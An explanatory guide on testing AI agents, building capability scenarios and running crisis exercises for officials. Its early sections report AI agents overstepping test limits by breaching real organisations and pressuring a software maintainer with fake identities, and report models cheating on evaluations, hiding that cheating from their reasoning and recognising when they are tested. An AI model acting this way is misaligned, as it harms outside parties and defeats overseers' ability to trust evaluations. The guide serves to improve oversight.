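Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, when the evidence had been in its records for about three months. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* dates the earliest incidents to April and reports that two of the organisations had not noticed.

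Anthropic found these three incidents among more than 141,000 runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Runs in a properly sealed environment gave the model no opportunity to reach a real organisation, so an estimate of how often models attack real systems when they can reach them would have to count only the runs with a working connection. Anthropic called the incidents an operational failure rather than a failure of the model's alignment. This is plausible where a model had been told that everything it could reach was simulated, but the effect on the organisations it entered was the same.

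UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

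The 19 actions came from only 10 of the 122 runs, so dividing actions by runs, which gives 16 per cent, overstates how many runs included one. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The 21 per cent is a poor guide to how a fresh copy of Mythos 5 would behave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Testers who want a reliable rate have to prevent each run from leaving anything behind for the next.

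Several choices and mistakes contributed to the behaviour. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but did not say what they could do on the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt made it look as if the agents could not complete the task without going beyond its scope. UK AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents that had all the instructions they needed did the same. Nobody was using purpose-built software to monitor the runs. General security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

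UK AISI had seen a smaller case before this. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, it described a task that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. UK AISI later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

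Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its own systems, and GitHub, the software platform involved in UK AISI's case, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were stunts to show off powerful products, but this evidence from outside the AI companies makes that hard to believe. The AI companies' explanations of the incidents still call for caution, because each company has an interest in blaming the test or the contractor rather than its model.

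People still disagree about whether such tests should ever have internet access. Irregular told CyberScoop that controlled access is sometimes critical because simulated threats are less realistic without it. But UK AISI ran every Zero Energy test with the internet off, and the Astra models built or repaired the tools they needed, so the strongest models can evidently show a great deal offline. If a missing tool would hide an ability, testers can often load approved tools into the sandbox beforehand. Open access should require a specific reason, as it now does at UK AISI.

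### When a model recognises the test

Even a perfectly contained test can produce an invalid result, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Recognising a test is known as evaluation awareness, and UK AISI called it the main limitation of its Astra result. METR (2026) also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

Suppose an agent recognises the simulation in 80 per cent of runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the others. The testers will measure a rate of 2 per cent, while the rate in real work could be 10 per cent. Tests can also overstate the rate, if an agent attacks freely because it treats the targets as imaginary. The Irregular case shows that such an agent can mistake real targets for imaginary ones. In UK AISI's incident, investigators found mixed evidence about whether the agents treated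 the people they contacted as real.

Disguising a test from the agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox and trying to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A more practical approach is to run two versions of the same task, one with more signs that it is a simulation and one with fewer. If the rate of misbehaviour changes, the testers know that awareness affects the model's behaviour and in which direction. If it stays the same, they have some reassurance, though the model may have recognised both versions as simulations. In either case, they should say so if they extend the result to real networks.

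### Cheating and how to score it

UK AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, without implying intent to deceive. All five models it examined in its cyber tests tried this at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the system running the test. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which UK AISI attributes partly to differences in training.

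These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that a tenth of UK AISI's published scores are wrong. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated any published result. The rates are lower bounds, because an automated monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some.

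A transcript reviewer checking for cheating has to look at what the agent did, because neither the model's answers nor its written reasoning is reliable evidence. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40 per cent of cases.

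Testers who find cheating have to decide how to score it. This was the main issue in METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

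An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model tries 20 tasks of the same length, solves 6 honestly, fails 6 honestly and cheats successfully on 8. The table sets its success rate under each rule beside METR's estimates for Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's time horizon for Sol (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 6 of 20 (30%) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
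| Leave those attempts out | 6 of 12 (50%) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 14 of 20 (70%) | Over 270 hours (beyond the reliable range) |

In the example, the model does the same things under all three rules, but its 50 per cent time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule, equal to their length under the second, and longer under the third.

METR normally uses the first rule, which can underestimate a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because doing so removed all of METR's data for several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It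 instead used test scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

Which successes to count depends on the question the test is meant to answer. A criminal has no reason to respect the scope of a test, so if an agent finds an unplanned route that would also exist in a real hospital, the ministry should count it as a success. It should not count a run in which the agent read the answer from the scoring software, since a real hospital has no such software. Testers can make this distinction only if they record how the agent succeeded.

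Sol's cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught related incidents, so METR thought people would probably have detected more dangerous tendencies too. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. That warning is reasonable, but it makes good behaviour very hard to interpret. METR says outsiders can't settle the matter with tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. It also reports that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request.

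### What to demand of an agent test

An official who receives the results of an agent test should first ask who independently checked that the test environment was isolated. A configuration file or prompt saying that the internet is off is not enough, because Irregular's models were told this while they were connected. Someone who did not build the environment should try to reach the internet from inside it, and a separate system should monitor outgoing traffic. Testers can use AI for part of this work. UK AISI has used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform, and it has published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Testers must repeat the check for each new model, because a newer agent may escape a barrier that contained earlier ones.

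Testers should also have a written stop procedure that lists which events end a run, who can end it at night or on a weekend, and whom to notify if something gets out of the test environment. OpenAI said after the incidents that it would review how it agrees on stop conditions, monitoring and incident notification with outside testers. Any incident report should give both the time from the first unsanctioned action to the first alert and the time from that alert to containment. At UK AISI, containment took about an hour after the alert, but most of the danger lay in the period before it, which lasted up to three days.

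The third thing to ask for is evidence that people read the transcripts. An automated monitor can screen thousands of runs, but somebody needs to read the runs it flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. If reviewers read 60 unflagged transcripts and find no cheating, up to about 5 per cent of the unflagged runs could still contain some. When there are only a dozen successful runs, reviewers should read them all. Reading them also helps reviewers notice mistakes in the set-up, such as the router setting in Zero Energy.

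Finally, the report should state its rule for handling cheating, preferably one fixed before the first run, and also give the score under the other rules. If the ministry's choice between restricting and releasing the hospital model depends on the rule, it should first have reviewers sort the disputed runs by whether the same shortcut would exist in a real hospital.

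## Building scenarios of how AI capabilities may develop

Testing can only assess AI models that already exist. If a health ministry replaces its hospitals' ageing records systems, the work may take four years, and by then attackers will have models that nobody can test today. The ministry needs to work out what those models might do, and how its plans would fare if AI advanced faster or more slowly than officials expect.

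### From the decision to the early indicators

Scenario writers should start with the decision their scenarios will inform, because it determines which differences between futures matter. Suppose a health ministry has to choose by next spring between new records systems and a national team that repairs software flaws in hospitals within days. British departments can take their background from *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science wrote with UK AISI and others as a shared baseline for the whole government. It updates the UK government's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. A shared baseline helps departments avoid planning for incompatible futures, though they will also share its blind spots, and the ministry would still need scenarios about hospitals.

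The scenarios need to run long enough to cover the slowest option. New records systems would not be ready until 2030, so scenarios ending in 2028 would include their cost but none of their benefit.

The writers then list the drivers, the uncertain developments that could change which option is better. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published an unusually full record of how it did this. It began with 25 drivers and kept the nine that seemed most relevant to policy and most independent of one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, which another driver partly covered. It then gave each of the nine a yes-or-no definition, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold.

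Assumptions stay the same in every scenario. For example, a ministry might assume that criminals can use the best models within a year of release. It should write this down, because readers rarely notice what doesn't vary.

Nine yes-or-no drivers produce 512 (2⁹) possible combinations. The think tank cut these down with a consistency check, looking for pairs and triplets of answers that could not sensibly occur together. One rule excluded every combination in which the United States and China are in an arms race but AI research is not automated, and that rule alone removes a quarter of the total.

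These rules deserve as much scrutiny as the finished stories, because readers never see the futures that the rules remove. Another rule excludes any future without an international agreement in which one developer is a year ahead of all its rivals while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. That combination is impossible if the front-runner is American but possible if it is Chinese, so the rule also removes a future in which a Chinese developer leads by a year. The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought this outcome plausible but less relevant to policy, so its absence from the scenarios doesn't show that open weights always lead to disaster.

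The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten stories and sent drafts to a panel of 20 experts. The drafts assumed an arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers thought a long stand-off was also possible, so the final version includes both endings. The published set, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five main scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

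Finally, each branch needs early indicators, which are observations that would be likely on that branch and unlikely on the others. "AI keeps improving" is useless as an indicator because it fits nearly every branch. "By June 2027 an agent takes over a test network while a security team is defending it" is better, because officials can check it and it would distinguish between two of the ministry's futures.

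### Four approaches

Writers can generate the branches in several ways, and the choice depends on what the ministry already knows.

| Approach | Fits when | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross two uncertain drivers | Two uncertainties dominate the decision | Leaves out everything else |
| Work back from an outcome | People agree on what they want or fear, and preparation takes years | The path may depend on people the planner can't influence |
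| Extrapolate a trend | A relevant measure has a regular history and the decision is near | The trend can bend, or measure the wrong thing |
| Write one detailed narrative | The reactions of companies and governments matter | Readers may take one story for the forecast |

The ministry could build four scenarios by combining two possibilities for AI agents with two for hospitals. Agents either can or can't break into networks with an active security team, and hospitals take either days or six weeks to repair a flaw. A repair team is useful wherever repairs would otherwise be slow, however skilled agents become. New records systems are worth their price only if agents can defeat active defenders, so the ministry needs a view about the future of AI only for this purchase. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI governance, recommends using scenarios this way to identify which questions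 are worth forecasting.

As drivers are added, there are soon too many combinations to examine by hand. Convergence Analysis puts the practical limit at about four to six drivers. It cites Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law, which had 486 possible combinations and so mostly examined each driver separately. This approach misses combined effects. For instance, a slower arrival of advanced AI may look safer on its own, but an early arrival could be better if the systems turn out to be easy to control. Kilian and colleagues had 14 drivers and more than 15 million combinations, which they reduced to four scenarios using a computer and a survey of experts. Those scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

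To work back from an outcome, the ministry might imagine that in 2030 no cyberattack closes an emergency department for more than a day. It would then ask what must be in place in 2029, what that requires in 2028, and so on back to next spring's budget. Convergence Analysis calls such plans "theories of victory" when the outcome is avoiding an existential catastrophe. It argues that it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. It also warns against outcomes that don't last, since even a constant 1 per cent annual risk comes to about 63 per cent over a century.

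### Four trajectories to 2030

The capability scenarios governments most often encounter are four trajectories from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents them, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts. The OECD paper combines a literature review, interviews with nine experts and comments from a wider group with extrapolations of the length of tasks AI can complete. The last column gives the paper's illustrative figures for the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time.

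| Trajectory | Assumptions | AI in mid-2030 | Software task length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Existing methods hit limits soon after 2025, or investment collapses, and no breakthrough makes up for it | Does tasks that take people hours, with detailed prompting and checking | 4 hours (one more doubling, then a plateau) |
| Progress slows | Methods mature, and larger models bring smaller gains | Does well-defined tasks of hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions | 2 days (each doubling takes 30% longer than the last) |
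| Progress continues | Larger models or new ideas bring gains at the recent rate | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer, within bounds that people set | 24 days (a doubling every seven months) |
| Progress accelerates | Larger models, breakthroughs and AI's own help with research all speed progress | Matches or surpasses people at most or all mental work, though most robots still lag | Over a month (each doubling is 10% faster than the last) |

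Hobbs and colleagues give a precedent from another technology for each trajectory. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed after its golden era, computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell ever faster from 2000 to 2020. These precedents show that all four patterns occur, but they don't show which one AI will follow.

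Evidence about how fast AI will progress is mixed. In favour of continued progress, one estimate is that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Such a training run might draw 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all US data centres at the time of the estimate. Whether progress accelerates depends partly on how much AI helps the people who build it. In one set of trials, coding assistants raised the rate at which programmers completed tasks by 26 per cent. In another, they slowed experienced programmers by about 20 per cent, although the programmers believed they were working faster. These trials used tools from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current tools.

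The experts mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues therefore give no probabilities. This is defensible, but readers could easily take the four equal-sized rows to mean that the scenarios are equally likely.

The OECD extrapolation stops at 43,830 minutes (about 730 hours), which is a calendar month of 24-hour days. Its "24 days" are therefore about 576 hours of human work, or roughly three and a half months in an ordinary job. Readers who assume eight-hour working days would underestimate the result by a factor of three.

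AI has already passed the lowest figure. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated could complete software tasks of about 12 hours, three times the level at which progress was supposed to stall. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. A ministry that uses these trajectories should restart each one from the latest measurement.

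The ministry should also look at variants in which some abilities advance further than others. In one variant of the stall scenario, AI improves at coding and mathematics but at little else. This would matter to the ministry even though an economist might call it a disappointing decade for AI, because finding flaws in hospital software is a coding task.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR calculates a time horizon by timing skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and having a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

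P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ]

where *t* is the time a task takes people, *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. Hobbs and colleagues report that GPT-5 had a horizon of 217 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 26 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a *k* of about 0.65. On that curve, the model would complete 39 per cent of tasks twice as long as its 50 per cent horizon.

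In May 2026, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed to reach it is

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

How long this takes depends on which past trend continues. In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time was 89 days for the trend since 2024 and 196 days for the trend since 2019. Later estimates by UK AISI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, were about four months, although UK AISI's was for the 80 per cent horizon.

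| Doubling time | Time to a 167-hour horizon | Date, counting from May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | June 2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | March 2028 |

The 89-day doubling time is probably a little too short, because a March correction by METR cut recent models' values by up to a fifth. But 16 hours is a lower bound, since METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. If the true figure in May was 32 hours, one more doubling had already happened, and at four months per doubling the date moves four months earlier, from June 2027 to February 2027.

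Requiring higher reliability makes the date later. If the gap between GPT-5's two horizons also holds for later models, an 80 per cent horizon of one working month arrives about three doublings after the 50 per cent one, or a year later if each doubling takes four months. The ministry should choose a success rate that suits the user. A criminal can often try again after a failure, but a hospital that lets an agent manage its records can't accept failure half the time.

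These calculations assume a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

*T*(1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*)

If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it is 10 per cent faster than the last, the 3.4 doublings take 12 months. If each takes 30 per cent longer than the last, they take 19 months. This range is wide but still useful for planning. Over ten doublings, the same assumptions give 26 months and 14 years, so a trend can support decisions about next year much better than decisions about 2035.

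Like other capability scores, a time horizon doesn't measure harm, and METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring, are tidier than a real attack. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. In the data that Hobbs and colleagues used, AI could answer science questions that take people about 12 hours, but its horizon for operating an ordinary computer was under two minutes. The ministry should use the trend for the kind of task closest to what it is worried about, and treat the resulting date as a deadline for retesting agents on hospital networks.

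### What forecasting panels expect

Expert panels usually give much later dates, though for a different event. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey's definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, expects it in 2047.

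People can easily leave out the condition when they quote the result. An expert who held both median views would give AGI about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, because half of 80 per cent is 40. RAND (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations used a looser definition, matching people at most economically useful mental work, and found 2030 to 2040 plausible, or possibly earlier. Neither date contradicts the extrapolation above, because AI could complete half of all month-long programming tasks in 2027 and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher for many years.

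However, panels have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would improve. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's biology panel also forecast too late a date for the virology test. In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But the same forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. A ministry might reasonably assume that AI will reach a given test score earlier than panels forecast, without assuming that harm will also come earlier.

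Convergence Analysis argues that planners should prepare for several futures because AI forecasts have a poor record. That seems right, but planners using scenarios still need forecasts. If a ministry can afford only one purchase and the better choice depends on how AI develops, somebody has to judge how likely each scenario is.

### How AI 2027 was built, and how it has done

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of how advanced AI may develop. It follows an invented company whose systems automate programming by March 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and loses control of its AI, which kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows development and regains control.

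The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next, and threw away early drafts. It supported the story and set its pace with separate forecasts of computing power, the arrival of automated programmers, the speed of later progress, AI systems' goals and the security of AI companies. It also used about 25 tabletop exercises to help work out how companies and governments might react, and more than 100 people commented on drafts.

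The scenario was detailed enough to check against events. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure the group later revised to "more like 75%", and most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If the 65 per cent pace held from publication onwards, the automated programmers would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027. At 75 per cent, they would arrive in late 2027.

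This is a respectable result, and few scenario writers expose themselves to such a check. But it was a self-assessment, and it covered the easiest part of the scenario. Someone who got 2025 roughly right by extending existing trends might still be wrong about what happens when AI automates its own development, and the scenario's most important claims concern that later period.

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the numbers. One version of the team's timeline model made each doubling of the time horizon take 10 per cent less time than the last. With *r* at 0.9, the formula above can never exceed 10*T* for any number of doublings, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, whether it starts at an hour or a second. Titotal objected that the model's answer hardly depended on what AI can do today, and that the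 team had given little evidence for a curve of this shape.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, accepted some of the technical criticisms, and the team corrected the model. He thought an imperfect model was better than none, and he defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI able to do month-long projects needs few new skills to do two-month ones, so later doublings should be easier. That argument is plausible, but it supports only some acceleration, not the specific assumption that each doubling is 10 per cent faster. Hobbs and colleagues use the same 10 per cent for their fastest trajectory and call it "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the trajectory would reach its end point in 2027 if each doubling were 30 per cent faster, in 2034 if each were 3 per cent faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a rebuilt model, which put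 full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the plot instead, arguing that the most advanced AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He pointed out that a world whose AI can transform medicine should also be much better at detecting and stopping a pandemic. This objection applies to many scenarios about misuse, including the ministry's. If agents get better at finding flaws in hospital software, hospital staff can use them to find and repair those flaws first, so the scenario needs to include a reason why they don't.

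### Vivid stories and anchored readers

A narrative can persuade people for reasons unrelated to its likelihood. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group's estimate was more than three times the first's, although its scenario also required the invasion. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

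*AI 2027* explains what causes the events it describes on nearly every page, and it reached readers in government. It argues that detail forces writers to notice gaps that a vague forecast would hide, and it invites critics to write rival scenarios. Both points are fair, but detail helps a scenario's writers more than its readers, who haven't seen the drafts that failed.

A single story can also anchor its readers to one date. AI 2027 has 2027 in its title, although Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2028 when it came out and his co-authors' estimates were later. Its two endings give no alternative to readers who doubt the pace, because both follow the same rapid progress until late 2027 and differ mainly in how people respond to it.

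Consulting several scenario sets helps somewhat, but they are less independent than they look. Kokotajlo and Lifland both advised the Centre for Future Generations, which also used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the same project, and the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report* gave input to the OECD paper. Any agreement among these sources is partly a result of the same people talking to one another.

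A better precaution is for officials to write down their own expectations before reading any narrative, and then to read at least two that differ in pace. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in the same month as *AI 2027*, makes a good counterpart. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. In November 2025 they and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint essay on their points of agreement. Both sides think nobody has yet worked out how to make AI reliably do what people intend, and both favour more transparency and auditing of AI companies. A government can act on those points without deciding whose timetable is right, just as the ministry can hire its repair team before it knows how good the agents of 2030 will be.

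## Running crisis exercises with officials

A ministry can put the officials in charge through a crisis scenario in a tabletop exercise, which may take only two hours. The exercise can show whether they would agree on what was happening and whether they would know who had the power to act. A scenario writer can't learn this by working alone, even if she can work out that a region would run short of emergency beds on the third day of an attack.

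### From a purpose to an after-action report

In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley reports that Howard Foard, who directs wargames and exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, asks clients why they want an exercise. He looks for a specific problem, such as a weak crisis communications plan, and for measurable objectives. The objective "to find out whether the people in the room can get a criminal's account closed within two hours" would help the ministry judge the result and choose players, which "to practise for an AI attack" would not. That exercise would need someone from the company and a lawyer who knows what the ministry may order.

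That objective suits a ministry with a plan to test. If no plan exists, organisers can use an exercise to explore what people would need. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that RAND designed its "Day After AGI" exercises for this purpose. The organisers wanted to know which issues players struggled to judge, which capabilities they wished they had, and which plans needed writing before a real crisis.

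A session takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 players act as the Cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. Each represents the interests of an office, such as the Treasury, without having to imitate anyone who has held it. The facilitator chairs the discussion in character as the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that anything the scenario doesn't mention is the same as today, so they can use what they already know about their institutions.

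In the first turn, an expert briefs the players and answers questions, and the facilitator leads them through their objectives and options. The second turn brings new events, usually bad ones. An event is most useful if it makes an earlier decision fail, because the players then have to work out what that decision depended on. Smaller complications help too. An exercise leader who works with energy companies told Hurley that the complications she uses range from a chief information officer stuck in a lift to a natural disaster and a cyberattack at the same time.

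The ministry's session might run like this (the details are invented):

| Minutes | What happens | What the note-takers record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–15 | An expert reports that a hospital has lost its records | Each player's written guess at the cause |
| 15–55 | Players agree on goals and choose actions | Who would carry out each action, and under what legal power |
| 55–65 | The expert reports a second attack, from accounts the company had already closed once | Which decisions have stopped working |
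| 65–100 | Players decide again | What they asked for and could not get |
| 100–120 | Players review their first decisions and what could have prevented the crisis | Disputes, and who will check each open question |

Asking for written guesses first makes it harder for a senior player to settle the matter by speaking early.

RAND's note-takers record the needs that players state and those that the discussion implies. Implied needs depend on the note-taker's interpretation, so having two people take notes separately and compare them is useful. Analysts then look for issues that came up in several sessions and write the after-action report. A good report keeps the players' recommendations separate from the analysts' own, because readers may trust one group more than the other.

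### Rules, referees and players

RAND's two-hour format is an open discussion. The facilitator doesn't rule on whether an action succeeds, and the organisers write the second turn in advance, so the crisis worsens whatever the players decide, and nobody learns whether their first decisions would have worked. In an exercise with fixed rules, the designers set the consequences of each action beforehand, sometimes with a die roll to represent luck. Players can see the results of their choices, and organisers can compare sessions more easily.

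Designers need to know how the world works before they can write fixed rules. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, reviews two centuries of wargame refereeing and describes how many nineteenth-century umpires replaced tables and dice with their own judgement because the rules were too slow. He cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who warns that a method that assumes people already understand a situation can prevent them from discovering anything about it. Nobody knows how much closing accounts would slow a group of criminals, so open discussion seems better for the ministry's first exercise. Once the ministry has a few candidate plans, it could compare them under fixed rules.

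A game in which players' actions have consequences needs an adjudicator to decide what each action achieves. Downes-Martin calls the adjudicator the dominant player, because that person controls the reality everyone else sees. A human adjudicator may know the politics of a ministry and can explain a ruling to players who object. An AI adjudicator costs less and can judge the same game many times without remembering its earlier rulings, which a person could not do. Organisers can limit either adjudicator's power by requiring a written reason for each ruling. They can also ask several people to estimate an action's chance of success independently, reveal all the estimates at once and use the median.

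Serving officials know what their institutions can do, and they may remember an exercise when a real crisis comes. They are also busy and may hesitate to admit ignorance in front of colleagues. Stand-ins, such as researchers and retired officials, are easier to assemble for repeated sessions and may speak more freely, but some will have to guess how an institution works. The four sessions that Smith and colleagues describe had 50 players, including 17 current or former government officials. Officials made up all 11 players in one session but only one of 12 in another. This variation is useful because a finding that appears in all four sessions doesn't depend on having officials in the room.

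Practitioners disagree about how realistic an exercise must be. Foard wants it as realistic as possible. But Epstein reports that in a survey he helped conduct, 16 experts on crisis exercises prioritized clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing, and did not call realism essential. The survey gathered expert opinion and did not measure what works, but it suggests that the ministry should pay for a good facilitator before mock news broadcasts.

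### A national champion and an open-weight rival

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that put senior policymakers through a crisis close to the one the ministry fears. RAND Europe developed the exercises with UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members over two turns.

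In the story, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer. This gave the players some power over the company, but using it meant admitting that the government had supervised the company badly and harming what they had called a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on a risk assessment that the developer provided voluntarily and might have slanted.

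In the second turn, an open-weight competitor appeared with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints. The effect on the government's options follows from the set-up:

| Option | When FlowGPT is the only such model | After the open-weight rival appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press the developer to restrict access | Could cut off many attackers | Attackers can switch to the rival |
| Have criminals' accounts closed | Slows attackers until they open new ones | Downloaded copies have no accounts to close |
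| Use public money to obtain information | The developer has a reason to cooperate | The rival's developer may owe the state nothing, and can't see who runs the copies |
| Repair and protect exposed systems | Reduces the harm | Still reduces the harm |
| Warn the organisations most at risk | Reduces the harm | Still reduces the harm |

A ministry that rehearsed only the first turn might conclude that it needs a better contract with the developer. After the second turn, it would see that the contract covers only one of the models that criminals can use. The repair team in the ministry's own plans would be useful in both turns.

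The officials spent much of their time deciding what they were facing. They had no agreed point at which a series of AI-enabled attacks goes from a routine problem to a national crisis, so they asked for governments to set escalation thresholds in advance. For example, the imagined health ministry could adopt a rule that ministers meet if two emergency departments close in one day. The officials also wanted systematic reviews of cyber defences, because their national agencies in the exercise could not say which infrastructure was most exposed or what to protect first.

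Officials asked for independent technical staff who could evaluate a model, and for regular information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage. They found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. They also wanted international arrangements that governments can activate quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. They did not settle whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries.

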